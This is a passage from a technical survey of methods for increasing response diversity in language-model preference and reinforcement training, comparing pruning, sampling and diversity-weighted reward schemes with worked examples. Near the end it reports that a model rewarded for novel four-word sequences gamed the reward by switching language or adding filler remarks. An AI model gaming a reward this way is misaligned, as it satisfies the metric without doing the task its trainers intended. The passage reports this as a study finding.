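The comparison between Bottom-k and Coreset is the most useful because both use the same loss and number of rejected responses. Clustering added 1.6 points on AlpacaEval and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, but made no difference on MT-Bench. Gupta and colleagues show that Bottom-k often picks several similar responses, which fits the idea that near-duplicates waste places in the rejected set. The second row used a different loss, so its lower scores cannot be attributed to selection alone.

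The theoretical case for Opt-Select assumes that suppressing one response also limits the probability of responses with nearby embeddings. This assumption is uncertain because Liang and colleagues found that similarity in meaning does not always match similarity in gradient.

Clustering can also pair the chosen response with a rejected one that says nearly the same thing. Suppose the best response is one of fourteen that recommend a mirror. The lowest-scoring of the other thirteen may become the rejected response for the mirror cluster, and training then raises the probability of one paraphrase while lowering that of another. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, pairs like this made chosen responses lose probability. Requiring a minimum distance between the chosen and rejected responses would prevent such pairs.

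### Copies and rare responses

Whether a rule can remove repetition depends on the information it uses. The table assumes that copies always get the same reward.

| Method | Information used | Can it keep two copies of one text? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Text | No |
| DAPO's dynamic sampling | Whether rewards differ | Yes |
| PODS | Reward | Yes |
| CPPO | Advantage | Yes |
| BPPO | Correctness and length | No |
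| FastRL | Advantage and n-grams | Only when refilling a batch |
| GRPODropout | Advantage and probability | Yes |
| AMPO with clusters | Reward and embedding | Only if one is chosen and the other rejected |

FastRL's main experiments are an exception. The number of responses had to fit a fixed batch size, so the program restored some of those it had dropped.

Selecting by reward helps keep a rare success, since PODS and CPPO both favour the less common outcome, but it doesn't help keep a rare method when many responses succeed. Suppose fifteen responses are correct, fourteen by the usual method and one by a new one. A rule that keeps four of the correct responses at random has a 27% chance of keeping the new method. The rule is unbiased because the new method gets a larger weight whenever it is kept, but most updates on such a group would miss it. A rule that keeps the shortest response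 would always drop the new method if that method takes longer to write out. FastRL would keep the new response if its wording differed enough, and GRPODropout would tend to keep it because it is improbable.

With graded rewards, PODS can also drop a rare, middling response that contains a useful idea, while keeping several near-duplicates at the extremes. A learned reward is also most likely to be wrong at the extremes, and Xiao and colleagues' results with highest–lowest pairs suggest this could matter.

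### Speed at equal accuracy

Most of the reported speedups compare the time for a fixed number of passes through the data, not the time to reach a given accuracy. These two measures can give quite different speedups. When Yang and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3-VL-8B on a second set of geometry problems, CPPO was 1.25 times as fast as GRPO, but average accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.3%. The speedup for PODS is more informative because it is based on the time to match GRPO's best accuracy.

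Fewer updates can account for part of a speedup. On GSM8K, training on the shortest pair was 3.15 times as fast as GRPO when the number of prompts per update stayed the same. It was 5.47 times as fast when BPPO filled each batch with pairs from more prompts, which reduced the number of updates. Accuracy hardly changed, at 76.93% and 76.62%.

Yang and colleagues later tested an improved FastRL with the same number of updates as GRPO. This version dropped responses before the forward passes for the old policy and the reference model, so it also avoided running those passes on the dropped responses. Two hundred steps took 8.8 hours instead of 25.2, with a similar peak accuracy.

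Dropping responses after scoring doesn't save the time spent generating them. If generation takes 49% of a step, as Gholipour and colleagues measured, removing all the other work would make training only 2.04 times as fast. The larger speedups come from runs where the update took most of the time. This helps explain why BPPO gained less on Geo3K, where responses averaged about 3,000 tokens, than on GSM8K, where they averaged about 260.

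Drawing fewer responses also saves generation time. Wu and colleagues' groups of two were 4.8 times as fast as groups of sixteen and lost 1.1 points of accuracy. That speedup is close to those from drawing sixteen responses and keeping two, although the comparison is rough because the models and data differ. A selection rule should still beat a smaller group at equal training time to justify generating responses that it then discards.

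## Drawing more varied responses

Pruning can only choose among responses the policy has already produced. If all sixteen recommend a mirror, the responses left after pruning will too. To get other ideas into the group, the program has to change how it draws responses. The responses then no longer follow the policy's own probabilities, which affects the update.

### What temperature can change

Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the scores by $T$, so a token that scores $\Delta$ higher than another is favored by odds of $e^{\Delta/T}$ to 1. Odds of a million to 1 at $T=1$ fall only to 1,000 to 1 at $T=2$, so a higher temperature mostly affects choices between tokens that already had similar probabilities, such as the wording of a long response.

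Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested single-choice answers. They told GPT-4o how often to give each answer, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked for one answer in each of 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1.0. For each of the six targets that called for more than one answer, the model gave the same answer in more than 94% of the calls. For the 70/30 target, it answered A all 200 times, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times.

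The scores for the 70/30 target explain why. The gap between A and B was 14.75 nats:

- At $T=1$, the odds of A are $e^{14.75}$ to 1, or about 2.5 million to 1.
- At $T=2$, the highest value the programming interface allows, they are $e^{7.375}$ to 1, or about 1,600 to 1.
- A 70/30 split has odds of 7 to 3, and $\ln(7/3)=0.847$. Reaching it takes a temperature of $14.75/0.847\approx17.4$.

A training program runs its own copy of the model, so it could set the temperature to 17.4, but that would also flatten the probabilities of the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 other tokens have scores 30 nats below A's. Each would get $e^{-30/17.4}=0.18$ times A's probability, so together they would be about 18,000 times as likely as A.

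These gaps are partly due to the test. The instruction to split 70/30 more than doubled the gap between A and B, which was 6.5 nats without it, and prompts in preference training rarely specify a distribution. For a target with three answers, the gap between the top two was only 3.75 nats, which would give odds of 6.5 to 1 at $T=2$.

The 94% figure applies only to GPT-4o. On the same six targets, the newer GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 46% to 95% of calls, and on the 70/30 target it gave the likelier answer 77% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at least as uniform as GPT-4o, giving its most common answer in 95% or more of calls.

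Changing the prompt increased the variety of responses more than changing the temperature did. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions in the role of people with given backgrounds. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the entropy of repeated answers by 0.07 nats. Varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the background description increased it by 0.42 nats. On open-ended survey questions, paraphrasing added an average of 0.98 nats across four smaller models, while changes to spacing and punctuation added 0.01. The gains were largest where answers had been most uniform. Jiang and colleagues found a much weaker effect of paraphrasing, but they studied longer responses and measured their similarity using embeddings.

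### Sampling without replacement

Sampling without replacement is a more direct way to avoid repeats. The program draws a response, removes it from the distribution, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. Done literally, this would require a list of every possible response. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) presents a method that doesn't need the list, for models that generate one token at a time.

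Their method starts from a known trick, which adds independent Gumbel noise, $-\ln(-\ln U)$ with $U$ uniform between 0 and 1, to the log-probability of every possible response. The response with the highest total is an ordinary sample, and the $k$ responses with the highest totals are a sample of $k$ without replacement.

Stochastic beam search finds those $k$ responses without listing the rest. The highest total among all responses that share an opening also follows a Gumbel distribution, centred on the log-probability of the opening, so the program can draw that maximum first. It then draws a value for each possible next token, conditional on the largest being equal to the opening's value. After each step it keeps the $k$ partial responses with the highest values. The number of model evaluations grows only in proportion to $k$ and the response length, as in ordinary sampling.

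The resulting set gives rare responses more room than the policy does, so a plain average over it is biased. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, correct this by weighting each response by the probability that it was the first one drawn, given the whole set. For a set of two responses $a$ and $b$, the weight of $a$ is

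$$w_a=\frac{1-p_b}{(1-p_a)+(1-p_b)}$$

Suppose the policy recommends a mirror with probability 0.90, cabinet doors with probability 0.06 and a black ceiling with probability 0.04, and words each recommendation the same way every time. If the rewards are 6, 9 and 3 respectively, the expected reward is 6.06.

| Set drawn | Probability of the set | Plain average reward | Weights | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
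| Mirror, cabinet doors | 0.597 | 7.5 | 0.904, 0.096 | 6.29 |
| Mirror, black ceiling | 0.398 | 4.5 | 0.906, 0.094 | 5.72 |
| Cabinet doors, black ceiling | 0.005 | 6.0 | 0.505, 0.495 | 6.03 |

Across the possible sets, the plain average has a mean of 6.30 and the weighted average has a mean of 6.06, which is the correct value. The same weights make the policy gradient unbiased. Subtracting the average reward of the other responses requires a second set of weights, because the responses are no longer independent. In tests on three small problems, this was the only estimator consistently among the best whether the distribution was concentrated or spread out.

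Sampling without replacement helps more when ordinary sampling often produces repeats. In the 2019 work, Kool and colleagues used it to estimate the average quality of a translation model's output for three sentences. It made the estimates much less noisy at temperatures below 0.5, where repeats were common, but made little difference at 0.5.

Stochastic beam search excludes only exact copies, which is a serious limit for preference training. "Hang a mirror" and "Add a mirror" can both stay in the set. Responses of 1,000 tokens almost never match exactly, so for them the method is nearly the same as ordinary sampling. Later uses in training include *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), which applies the method to optimisation problems instead of language.

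### Several responses in one answer

A model that repeats itself across separate calls can still avoid repetition within one call, because its earlier answers are in its context. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a list of 20 answers that followed the target distribution, the lists matched the targets closely. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, averaged 0.03 for the lists and 0.52 for single answers. Lists of one did as badly as single answers, and lists of five were long enough to get most of the improvement.

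The items in a list are not independent draws, though. The order of the 20 answers was nearly the same in every list, with rank correlations above 0.96. The model seems to have produced one sequence and repeated it, so a second list would have added very little.

In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, the prompt requests several responses, such as five, with a probability for each. It can also request only unlikely responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10. On poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses per prompt, the method raised semantic diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting, measured as one minus the average cosine similarity.

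They also used poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 to measure how much of the base model's diversity survives training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, the score was 10.8% with ordinary prompting and about 30% with verbalized sampling. The trained model could evidently still produce many of the alternatives that no longer appeared with ordinary prompting.

People who compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) saw a smaller difference, and for jokes nearly all of it came from asking for a list:

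| Task | One response per call | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Later comparisons also cast doubt on the value of the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers. GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the correct answers with a plain list and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling on recent models. They suggest this is because they tuned the length of the lists and drew far more responses per prompt than earlier studies did.

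Their own method uses a random number generator, rather than the model, to make random choices. For a story, the model first names the decisions to make, such as setting and narrator. It lists options for the first decision, the generator picks one, and the model then lists options for the next decision in light of that choice. On open-ended chat prompts with Claude Opus 4.8, 256 responses had a Vendi score 7.1 times that of ordinary sampling, counting only responses of adequate quality. About 55 of these responses were as varied as 256 from plain lists, and about 12 were as varied as 256 from verbalized sampling. These comparisons count only finished responses, not the lists of options, which also take time to generate.

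### Branching from a shared opening

Branching generates one opening and continues it several times. If both the opening and the continuations are sampled from the policy as usual, each complete response has the same probability as it would without branching. But responses that share an opening are more alike than independent ones. If the opening recommends a mirror, all eight continuations will give advice about mirrors. Branching mainly saves computation and shows which part of a response led to the reward.

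Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) use it for the second purpose, with verifiable rewards, in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*. They cut each response's reasoning at 90% of its length, generate eight continuations, and replace the response's reward with their average. A lucky guess then gets a lower reward, because most continuations of the same reasoning fail. Generation takes about twice as much compute.

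Nemotron-3-Nano scored 95.4% on the 2026 AIME competition after training on mathematics with this method, compared with 91.5% after training with GRPO using sixteen responses per prompt and 91.9% with GRPO using 128. On one of the two coding benchmarks, the method did no better than GRPO. All these scores come from the training checkpoints that did best on the same benchmarks, which inflates the results for every method. The comparison suggests that better reward estimates help, but it gives no evidence about whether more varied responses do.

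*BranchGRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies branching to image and video generation, with rewards from models of human preference. An image model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. BranchGRPO splits the process in two at four of these steps, giving sixteen images per prompt. Each branch adds a mix of shared and separate noise, scaled so that each image on its own has the same distribution as without branching. In the image tests, one update took 493 seconds instead of 698, and the preference score was slightly higher (0.363 against 0.360).

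In a test of whether branching reduced variety, 4,096 branched images had nearly the same distribution as 4,096 ordinary ones. This test can't detect whether the sixteen images for one prompt have become more alike, because the pooled distributions could match even if every group were repetitive.

### Starting with more candidates

Starting many candidates and dropping most of them early gives a program more to choose from and takes less computation than finishing them all. *Expand and Prune* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to image generation. The program starts 48 images per prompt. Partway through, it roughly predicts each finished image, scores the predictions with a reward model, and keeps the 24 whose scores vary most. It later repeats this and finishes only 12.

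The method scored 24.01 on PickScore, a model of human preferences for images, compared with 23.32 for a version of GRPO that finished 24 images. Training was 1.26 times as fast. The method prunes images based only on reward, so, like PODS, it can keep near-duplicates and drop an unusual image with a middling score.

This is hard to apply to text. An image model can estimate the whole picture from a half-finished one in a single step, but the end of a written response is harder to predict from its first half. A program would need to generate the rest or train another model to predict the response's reward.

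### Correcting the gradient

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the policy $\pi$. If the program draws from another distribution $\mu$, it has to weight each response by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(y)\,s(y)\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,A(y)\,s(y)\right]$$

This works only if $\mu$ gives some probability to every response that $\pi$ can produce. Nucleus sampling does not, because it rules out unlikely tokens altogether. The average reward used to compute the advantages needs the same weights.

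Suppose a new sampler draws the three kitchen recommendations equally often. The mirror's weight is $0.9/0.333=2.7$, and the others have weights of 0.18 and 0.12. In a sample with one of each, the mirror has 90% of the total weight, the same as its probability under the policy. The effective sample size, defined for weighted samples as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is 1.2, so the three different responses count for little more than one.

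A full correction thus cancels the extra emphasis on rare responses, so the update is the same on average as with ordinary sampling. The new sampler can then help only by making the update less noisy. Without the correction, rare responses keep their extra influence, but the update is biased, just as when a program drops copies without reweighting. This bias may be acceptable when the aim is to teach the policy a good response it seldom produces, but it also gives rare bad responses more weight than their frequency justifies.

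For long responses, the weights become unusable. If the log of the ratio varies independently across tokens with a standard deviation of only 0.1, its sum over 1,000 tokens has a variance of 10. If that sum is roughly normal, the effective sample size is a fraction $e^{-10}$ of the actual sample size, or about one in 22,000.

How serious the problem is depends on the method:

- **Temperature.** GRPO's ratio $\rho$ does not correct for a higher sampling temperature if the program computes both of its probabilities at $T=1$. Computing both at the sampling temperature gives the right gradient for the model as sampled at that temperature. At $T=1$ the trained model will then be less varied than it was during training.
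- **Lists and verbalized sampling.** The probability that belongs in the denominator is that of the response given the list prompt and the earlier items. The number the model writes next to the response is no substitute. Training on the list prompt itself avoids the mismatch, but it teaches the model to write better lists, which may not improve its single answers.
- **Branching.** Ordinary continuations need no weights, but they are a poor group for GRPO, because the updates to a shared opening largely cancel. Qian and colleagues avoid this by giving each original response one averaged reward. Their program also replaces some wrong responses with correct continuations, which does change the distribution.
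- **Expand and Prune.** The surviving images overrepresent high and low rewards, and the training objective has no term to correct for this.

Lists and verbalized sampling are better suited to DPO than to GRPO, because the DPO loss takes a labeled pair of responses from any source and its gradient is exact for any sampler. The sampler still determines which comparisons the policy learns from, and the policy learns little from a rejected response it would never have generated.

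### Varied samples and better models

More varied samples do not guarantee a better trained model, and for several of these methods the evidence is only about the samples, not the models trained on them. The table covers the studies discussed in this section.

| Method | Variety of samples | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | More varied survey answers | Not tested |
| *Gacha Decoding* | More varied chat, stories and images | Not tested |
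| Stochastic beam search | More varied translations | Gradient estimators tested on small problems |
| Verbalized sampling | More varied writing and answers | Fine-tuning on synthetic questions |
| *PRISM* | More varied responses | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code |
| Double rollout | Not tested | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code |
| *BranchGRPO* | No visible loss in pooled images | Image and video generation |
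| *Expand and Prune* | Selects for varied rewards only | Image generation |

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling as a way to generate training data. They had two models write 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions each, had another model write the solutions, and fine-tuned three small Qwen models on the results. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it was 30.6% with questions requested one at a time, 34.3% with questions from plain lists and 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling. The test was quite different from preference training because the variety was in the questions, and the models learned by imitation, without comparing good and bad responses.

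*PRISM* (2026) comes closer to the problem of repeated responses to one prompt. It gives the model a controllable way to produce different kinds of correct response and uses these responses in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. It reports that variety lasted through training but collapsed in a model prepared by standard fine-tuning.

Changing the model's weights is another way to get varied samples. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some layers of a finished model to their pretrained values. This increased variety on questions with many correct answers, even when the finished model was already using verbalized sampling, and the answers remained mostly correct. If the restored model is then trained as the policy, its samples need no correction because they come from the model being updated.

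## Rewarding responses for being different

A program can also leave the sampler unchanged and adjust how much each response counts. If fourteen of sixteen responses recommend a mirror, an equally good response about cabinet doors can count more than any one of the fourteen. SALT reweights responses by the geometry of their gradients. The methods below compare the responses themselves, by probability, wording, meaning or strategy.

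### An unusual good response against a usual poor one

DPO trains on one pair per prompt, so the only way to favour variety without changing the loss is to choose the pair differently. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, introduce a method called DivPO, which chooses it in these steps:

1. The program draws a pool of responses from the model and scores each with a reward model.
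2. It takes a threshold $\rho$, a percentage of the distance between the pool's lowest and highest rewards. Responses within $\rho$ of the highest reward form the chosen set, and those within $\rho$ of the lowest form the rejected set.
3. It marks the most unusual response in the chosen set as chosen, and the most usual one in the rejected set as rejected.
4. It trains on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

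At $\rho=0$, this is the usual pairing of the highest-reward response with the lowest. At $\rho=50\%$, every response in the pool belongs to one of the two sets. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual a response is: low probability under the model, use of words that are rare in the rest of the set, and a large language model's judgment.

Suppose the fourteen mirror responses score between 5 and 9, depending on how well they are written, while the cabinet doors score 8 and the black ceiling scores 6. With $\rho$ at 30%, the margin is 1.2 points. The usual rule pairs the best mirror response with the worst. DivPO chooses the cabinet doors, which score above 7.8, and rejects a badly written mirror response. The black ceiling also scores low enough to be rejected, but it is unusual, so DivPO doesn't reject it.

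In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. Before training, more than 10% of the people it invented were called Astrid. The table shows the number of different values per valid output in 10,000 attempts, averaged over the three attributes. Both training runs sampled new responses from the current policy.

| Model | Different values per valid output | Valid outputs |
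|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The 45.6% difference from DPO that Lanchantin and colleagues report is in percentage points, and DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's. The test favours DivPO because training and evaluation used the same single prompt, and the word-frequency measure rewards almost exactly what the evaluation counts.

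In a second test, the models had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title, and the evaluation used new titles. With $\rho$ at 30% and probability as the measure, DivPO's responses contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen responses from the DPO model used 31 distinct words, and eleven of the responses included "witness". The DivPO model used 58 distinct words, none more than five times, and its responses had the same average reward.

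The original Llama model then wrote full stories from these keywords. Stories from DivPO's keywords had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's, again with slightly lower rewards. Counting distinct words doesn't measure whether the plots differed.

In both tests the trained model wrote only a few words, so an improbable response nearly always had different content. A long response can be improbable just because it is oddly phrased. For the kitchen prompt, the probability measure might score a clumsy recommendation of a mirror higher than a fluent one about cabinet doors.

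### Lowering the reward of similar responses

Group methods can put the comparison into the reward. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, divide each response's reward by its total similarity to the group, including itself:

$$\tilde R_i=\frac{R_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}s_{ij}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of responses $i$ and $j$. The program divides a response's reward by a number close to 1 if the response is unlike any other, and by 8 if it is one of eight copies. It then calculates advantages from the new rewards as usual.

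The justification comes from survey statistics, where dividing by a person's chance of being sampled corrects for sampling some people more often than others. A response's total similarity estimates how often the policy writes something like it. Dividing by that estimate should make common and rare kinds of good response count about equally.

Chen and colleagues trained a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 54.8% to 56.7% with GRPO, and from 56.0% to 58.2% with Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Almost all of the GRPO gain came from solving two more of the 30 AIME problems and one more of the 40 AMC problems, so chance could explain it. But accuracy also rose with a second embedding model (by 1.5 and 1.6 points) and with Qwen3-4B (by 0.9 and 0.8 points).

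### Counting strategies and meanings

Embeddings respond to topic and tone as well as ideas. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use a language model to sort a problem's eight solutions by strategy, with instructions to ignore differences in notation and detail. They multiply the ordinary GRPO advantage by a weight that falls with the size of the response's cluster, $f_i$:

$$A_i'=\frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

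At $\alpha=0$ this is plain GRPO, and at $\alpha=1$ the correct responses in a cluster together get as much weight as a single unweighted response.

Their main measure is the share of problems solved within $k$ attempts, which they average over all $k$ up to a limit. With a limit of 64, this average for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME was 13.1% before training, 11.6% after plain GRPO and 16.0% after the weighted version. On medical cases the three scores were much closer, at 55.5%, 56.0% and 56.4%.

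Hu and colleagues also checked by hand how many human solution methods appeared in 32 attempts at each of 20 AIME problems. The trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on sixteen. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the untrained model found two. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with plain GRPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

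DARLING, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, applies the weight to the reward instead of the advantage. A classifier decides which responses have the same meaning, and the program multiplies each reward by the share of the other responses that differ:

$$\tilde r_i=r_i\times\frac{G-f_i}{G-1}$$

DARLING also drops the division by the standard deviation. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 chat prompts with a reward model. The last column is the number of meaningfully different responses per prompt on NoveltyBench.

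| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Different responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING with the division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING beat plain GRPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval, but 3.8 of those points came from dropping the division, a change unrelated to diversity. The variety score also needs some caution, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human annotations that NoveltyBench used for its own. The benchmark therefore measures something close to what training rewarded. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, where another language model judged quality, DARLING's rating was 905, compared with 659 for GRPO and 639 for DivPO.

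### Eight correct responses

Where the weight is applied matters a great deal when every response is correct. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct, seven using the usual method and one using a new method. Plain GRPO gives each a reward of 1 and an advantage of zero, so the group provides no learning signal.

A weight of one over the cluster size, applied to the rewards, changes them to 1/7 for each usual response and 1 for the new one. The mean is $(7\times\tfrac17+1)/8=0.25$. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are −0.107 for each usual response and +0.75 for the new one. The update is

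$$g=\tfrac18\big(0.75\,s_{\text{new}}-7\times0.107\,\bar s_{\text{usual}}\big)=0.094\,(s_{\text{new}}-\bar s_{\text{usual}})$$

where $\bar s_{\text{usual}}$ is the average score gradient of the seven. The group now teaches something. It makes the new method more likely and the usual, equally correct method less likely. The push stops when a group contains four responses of each kind, because their rewards are then equal.

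The table compares the methods on this group. The DRA-GRPO entries are based on an assumed similarity of 0.9 between responses that use the same solution method and 0.7 between responses that use different ones.

| Method | Rewards: usual, new | Advantage of each usual response | Advantage of the new response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DARLING | 0.143, 1 | −0.11 | +0.75 |
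| DRA with Dr. GRPO | 0.141, 0.169 | −0.004 | +0.025 |
| DRA with GRPO | 0.141, 0.169 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

DARLING's weights happen to equal one over the cluster size for this split. The method of Hu and colleagues has no effect here because it multiplies advantages that are already zero. It therefore could not reinforce a new way of solving a problem that the model always solves.

DRA gives the two methods only slightly different rewards before the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. The usual method appears seven times as often as the other, but its total similarity is only 1.2 times as high, because even different solutions to one problem have similar embeddings. The division then turns this small difference into the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, and it would do the same if the difference came from a stray phrase.

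Hu and colleagues' weights take effect once the group contains a mistake. If a wrong response with its own method replaces one of the seven usual responses, plain GRPO gives each correct response +0.38, so the usual method gets 86% of the upward push. With $\alpha=1$, the six remaining usual responses share a total of 0.38 and the correct response with the new method still gets 0.38, so each of the two methods gets half.

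The wrong response keeps its full advantage of −2.65, and the eight advantages add up to −1.89 instead of zero, so the update also lowers the probability of whatever all eight responses have in common. If the wrong response had used the usual method, it would have belonged to a cluster of seven and received only −0.38. The rule therefore penalises the mistake seven times as heavily because the method was unusual, which seems at odds with the rule's purpose.

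Shifting weight to a rare method may also lower accuracy. If the usual method works 95% of the time and the new one 30%, a group in which every response is correct contains only successes from both, so rewarding the new method there ignores its higher failure rate. Groups in which the new method fails will shift weight away from it.

### Whether maximising reward causes the collapse

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers a theoretical reason for weights of this kind. Suppose a policy chooses directly among a few outcomes, with probabilities $p_i$ and rewards $r_i$. Following the gradient of expected reward in small steps changes the odds between two outcomes at the rate

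$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i(r_i-\bar r)-p_j(r_j-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, since the policy learns about an outcome only as often as it produces it. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers make up the other 0.2. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but their terms are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common one pulls ahead even though neither is better.

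The argument's conclusions, that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration or regularisation and that the odds diverge exponentially, are too strong for equal rewards. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct answer's advantage equals the share of wrong answers. As the wrong answers disappear, so does the drift, and the odds grow more and more slowly. If every outcome has the same reward, the odds don't change. The drift also comes from how training proceeds, since expected reward is the same whichever of two equally correct answers the model favours. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that with a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the two answers in their original ratio. Still, the formula plausibly explains why their model, rewarded equally for saying 1 or 2, usually settled on 1.

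Inverse probability scaling removes the multiplier by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, treated as a constant. With $z_i$ for the score that the policy gives outcome $i$, the dynamics become

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

This is zero when $p_i=r_i/\sum_k r_k$, so training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In practice, the program estimates an outcome's probability by its frequency $\hat p$ in the group and uses $r/\max(\hat p,\varepsilon)$ as the reward. The $\varepsilon$ keeps rare outcomes from getting very large rewards.

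With verifiable rewards, the target is an even split among correct outcomes. With a reward model, the target makes each response's probability proportional to its reward, which gives odd results. Kitchen responses with rewards of 9, 6 and 3 would end up with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%, so the policy would recommend the black ceiling one time in six. The method also needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which learned rewards lack. Adding 10 to every reward would change the split to 40%, 33% and 27%, although the Bradley–Terry model treats the two sets of rewards as identical.

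Its best results come from puzzles with a known list of valid answers. A language model trained with plain GRPO produced 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid three-dimensional shapes and 9.5% of the valid Boolean programs. With inverse probability scaling, it produced 44%, 90% and 61%. The 44% for causal graphs is the highest result from fifteen combinations of group size and $\varepsilon$, which ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%. Groups of four reached only 17.6%, little better than GRPO, because four samples are too few to estimate well how common an outcome is.

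Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so each would have a frequency of one in $G$ and the scaling would change nothing. To use the method on ordinary text, the program must first group the responses that count as the same outcome.

### New wording and wrong answers

A model rewarded for being different can earn the reward through superficial differences. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing DARLING's classifier with the share of a response's four-word sequences that occur in no other response. On competition mathematics, the model learned to earn this reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 22.5% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% after plain GRPO and 26.9% after DARLING. In chat, the wording-based reward did nearly as well as the classifier on quality, but it produced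 only 3.59 different responses per prompt on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.49 for the classifier.

A classifier that compares meaning makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. One test prompt asked for a single website for buying a leather wallet, without the reasoning behind the choice. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it justified every choice at length despite the instruction. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they gave different reasons, though someone looking for a shop would probably consider them the same answer.

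When the diversity term is multiplied by the reward, a wrong answer with a reward of zero gets nothing for being unusual. If the two were added, a unique wrong answer would get $0+1$, almost as much as the $1+\tfrac17$ for each of seven similar correct answers. Multiplying protects less when the reward includes points for something besides correctness. DRA-GRPO's experiments also rewarded correct formatting, so an unusual wrong answer in the right format could get more than a common wrong answer in the same format.

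When rewards are negative, multiplying them by a diversity factor favors repeated responses over unusual ones. If two bad responses both score −1, a factor of 1/7 raises the repeated one to −0.14, while a factor of 1 leaves the unusual one at −1. The reward model used for DARLING gives negative scores, so an implementation would need to shift them above zero before multiplying.

The answer check also can't verify the reasoning behind a response. A solution that reaches the right number through a mistake or a lucky guess is likely to look unlike the others, so it would get extra weight as a new strategy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good way yet to check the reasoning of varied solutions at scale.

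### The cost and errors of the judge

DRA-GRPO's small embedding model lengthened a training step from 84 to 90 seconds. A language-model judge can require far more computation. Hu and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, and the judge received all eight solutions to each problem in one prompt. The researchers allowed solutions of up to 20,480 tokens for the newer models, so that prompt could exceed 160,000 tokens. Two further calls converted the judge's output into a list of cluster numbers.

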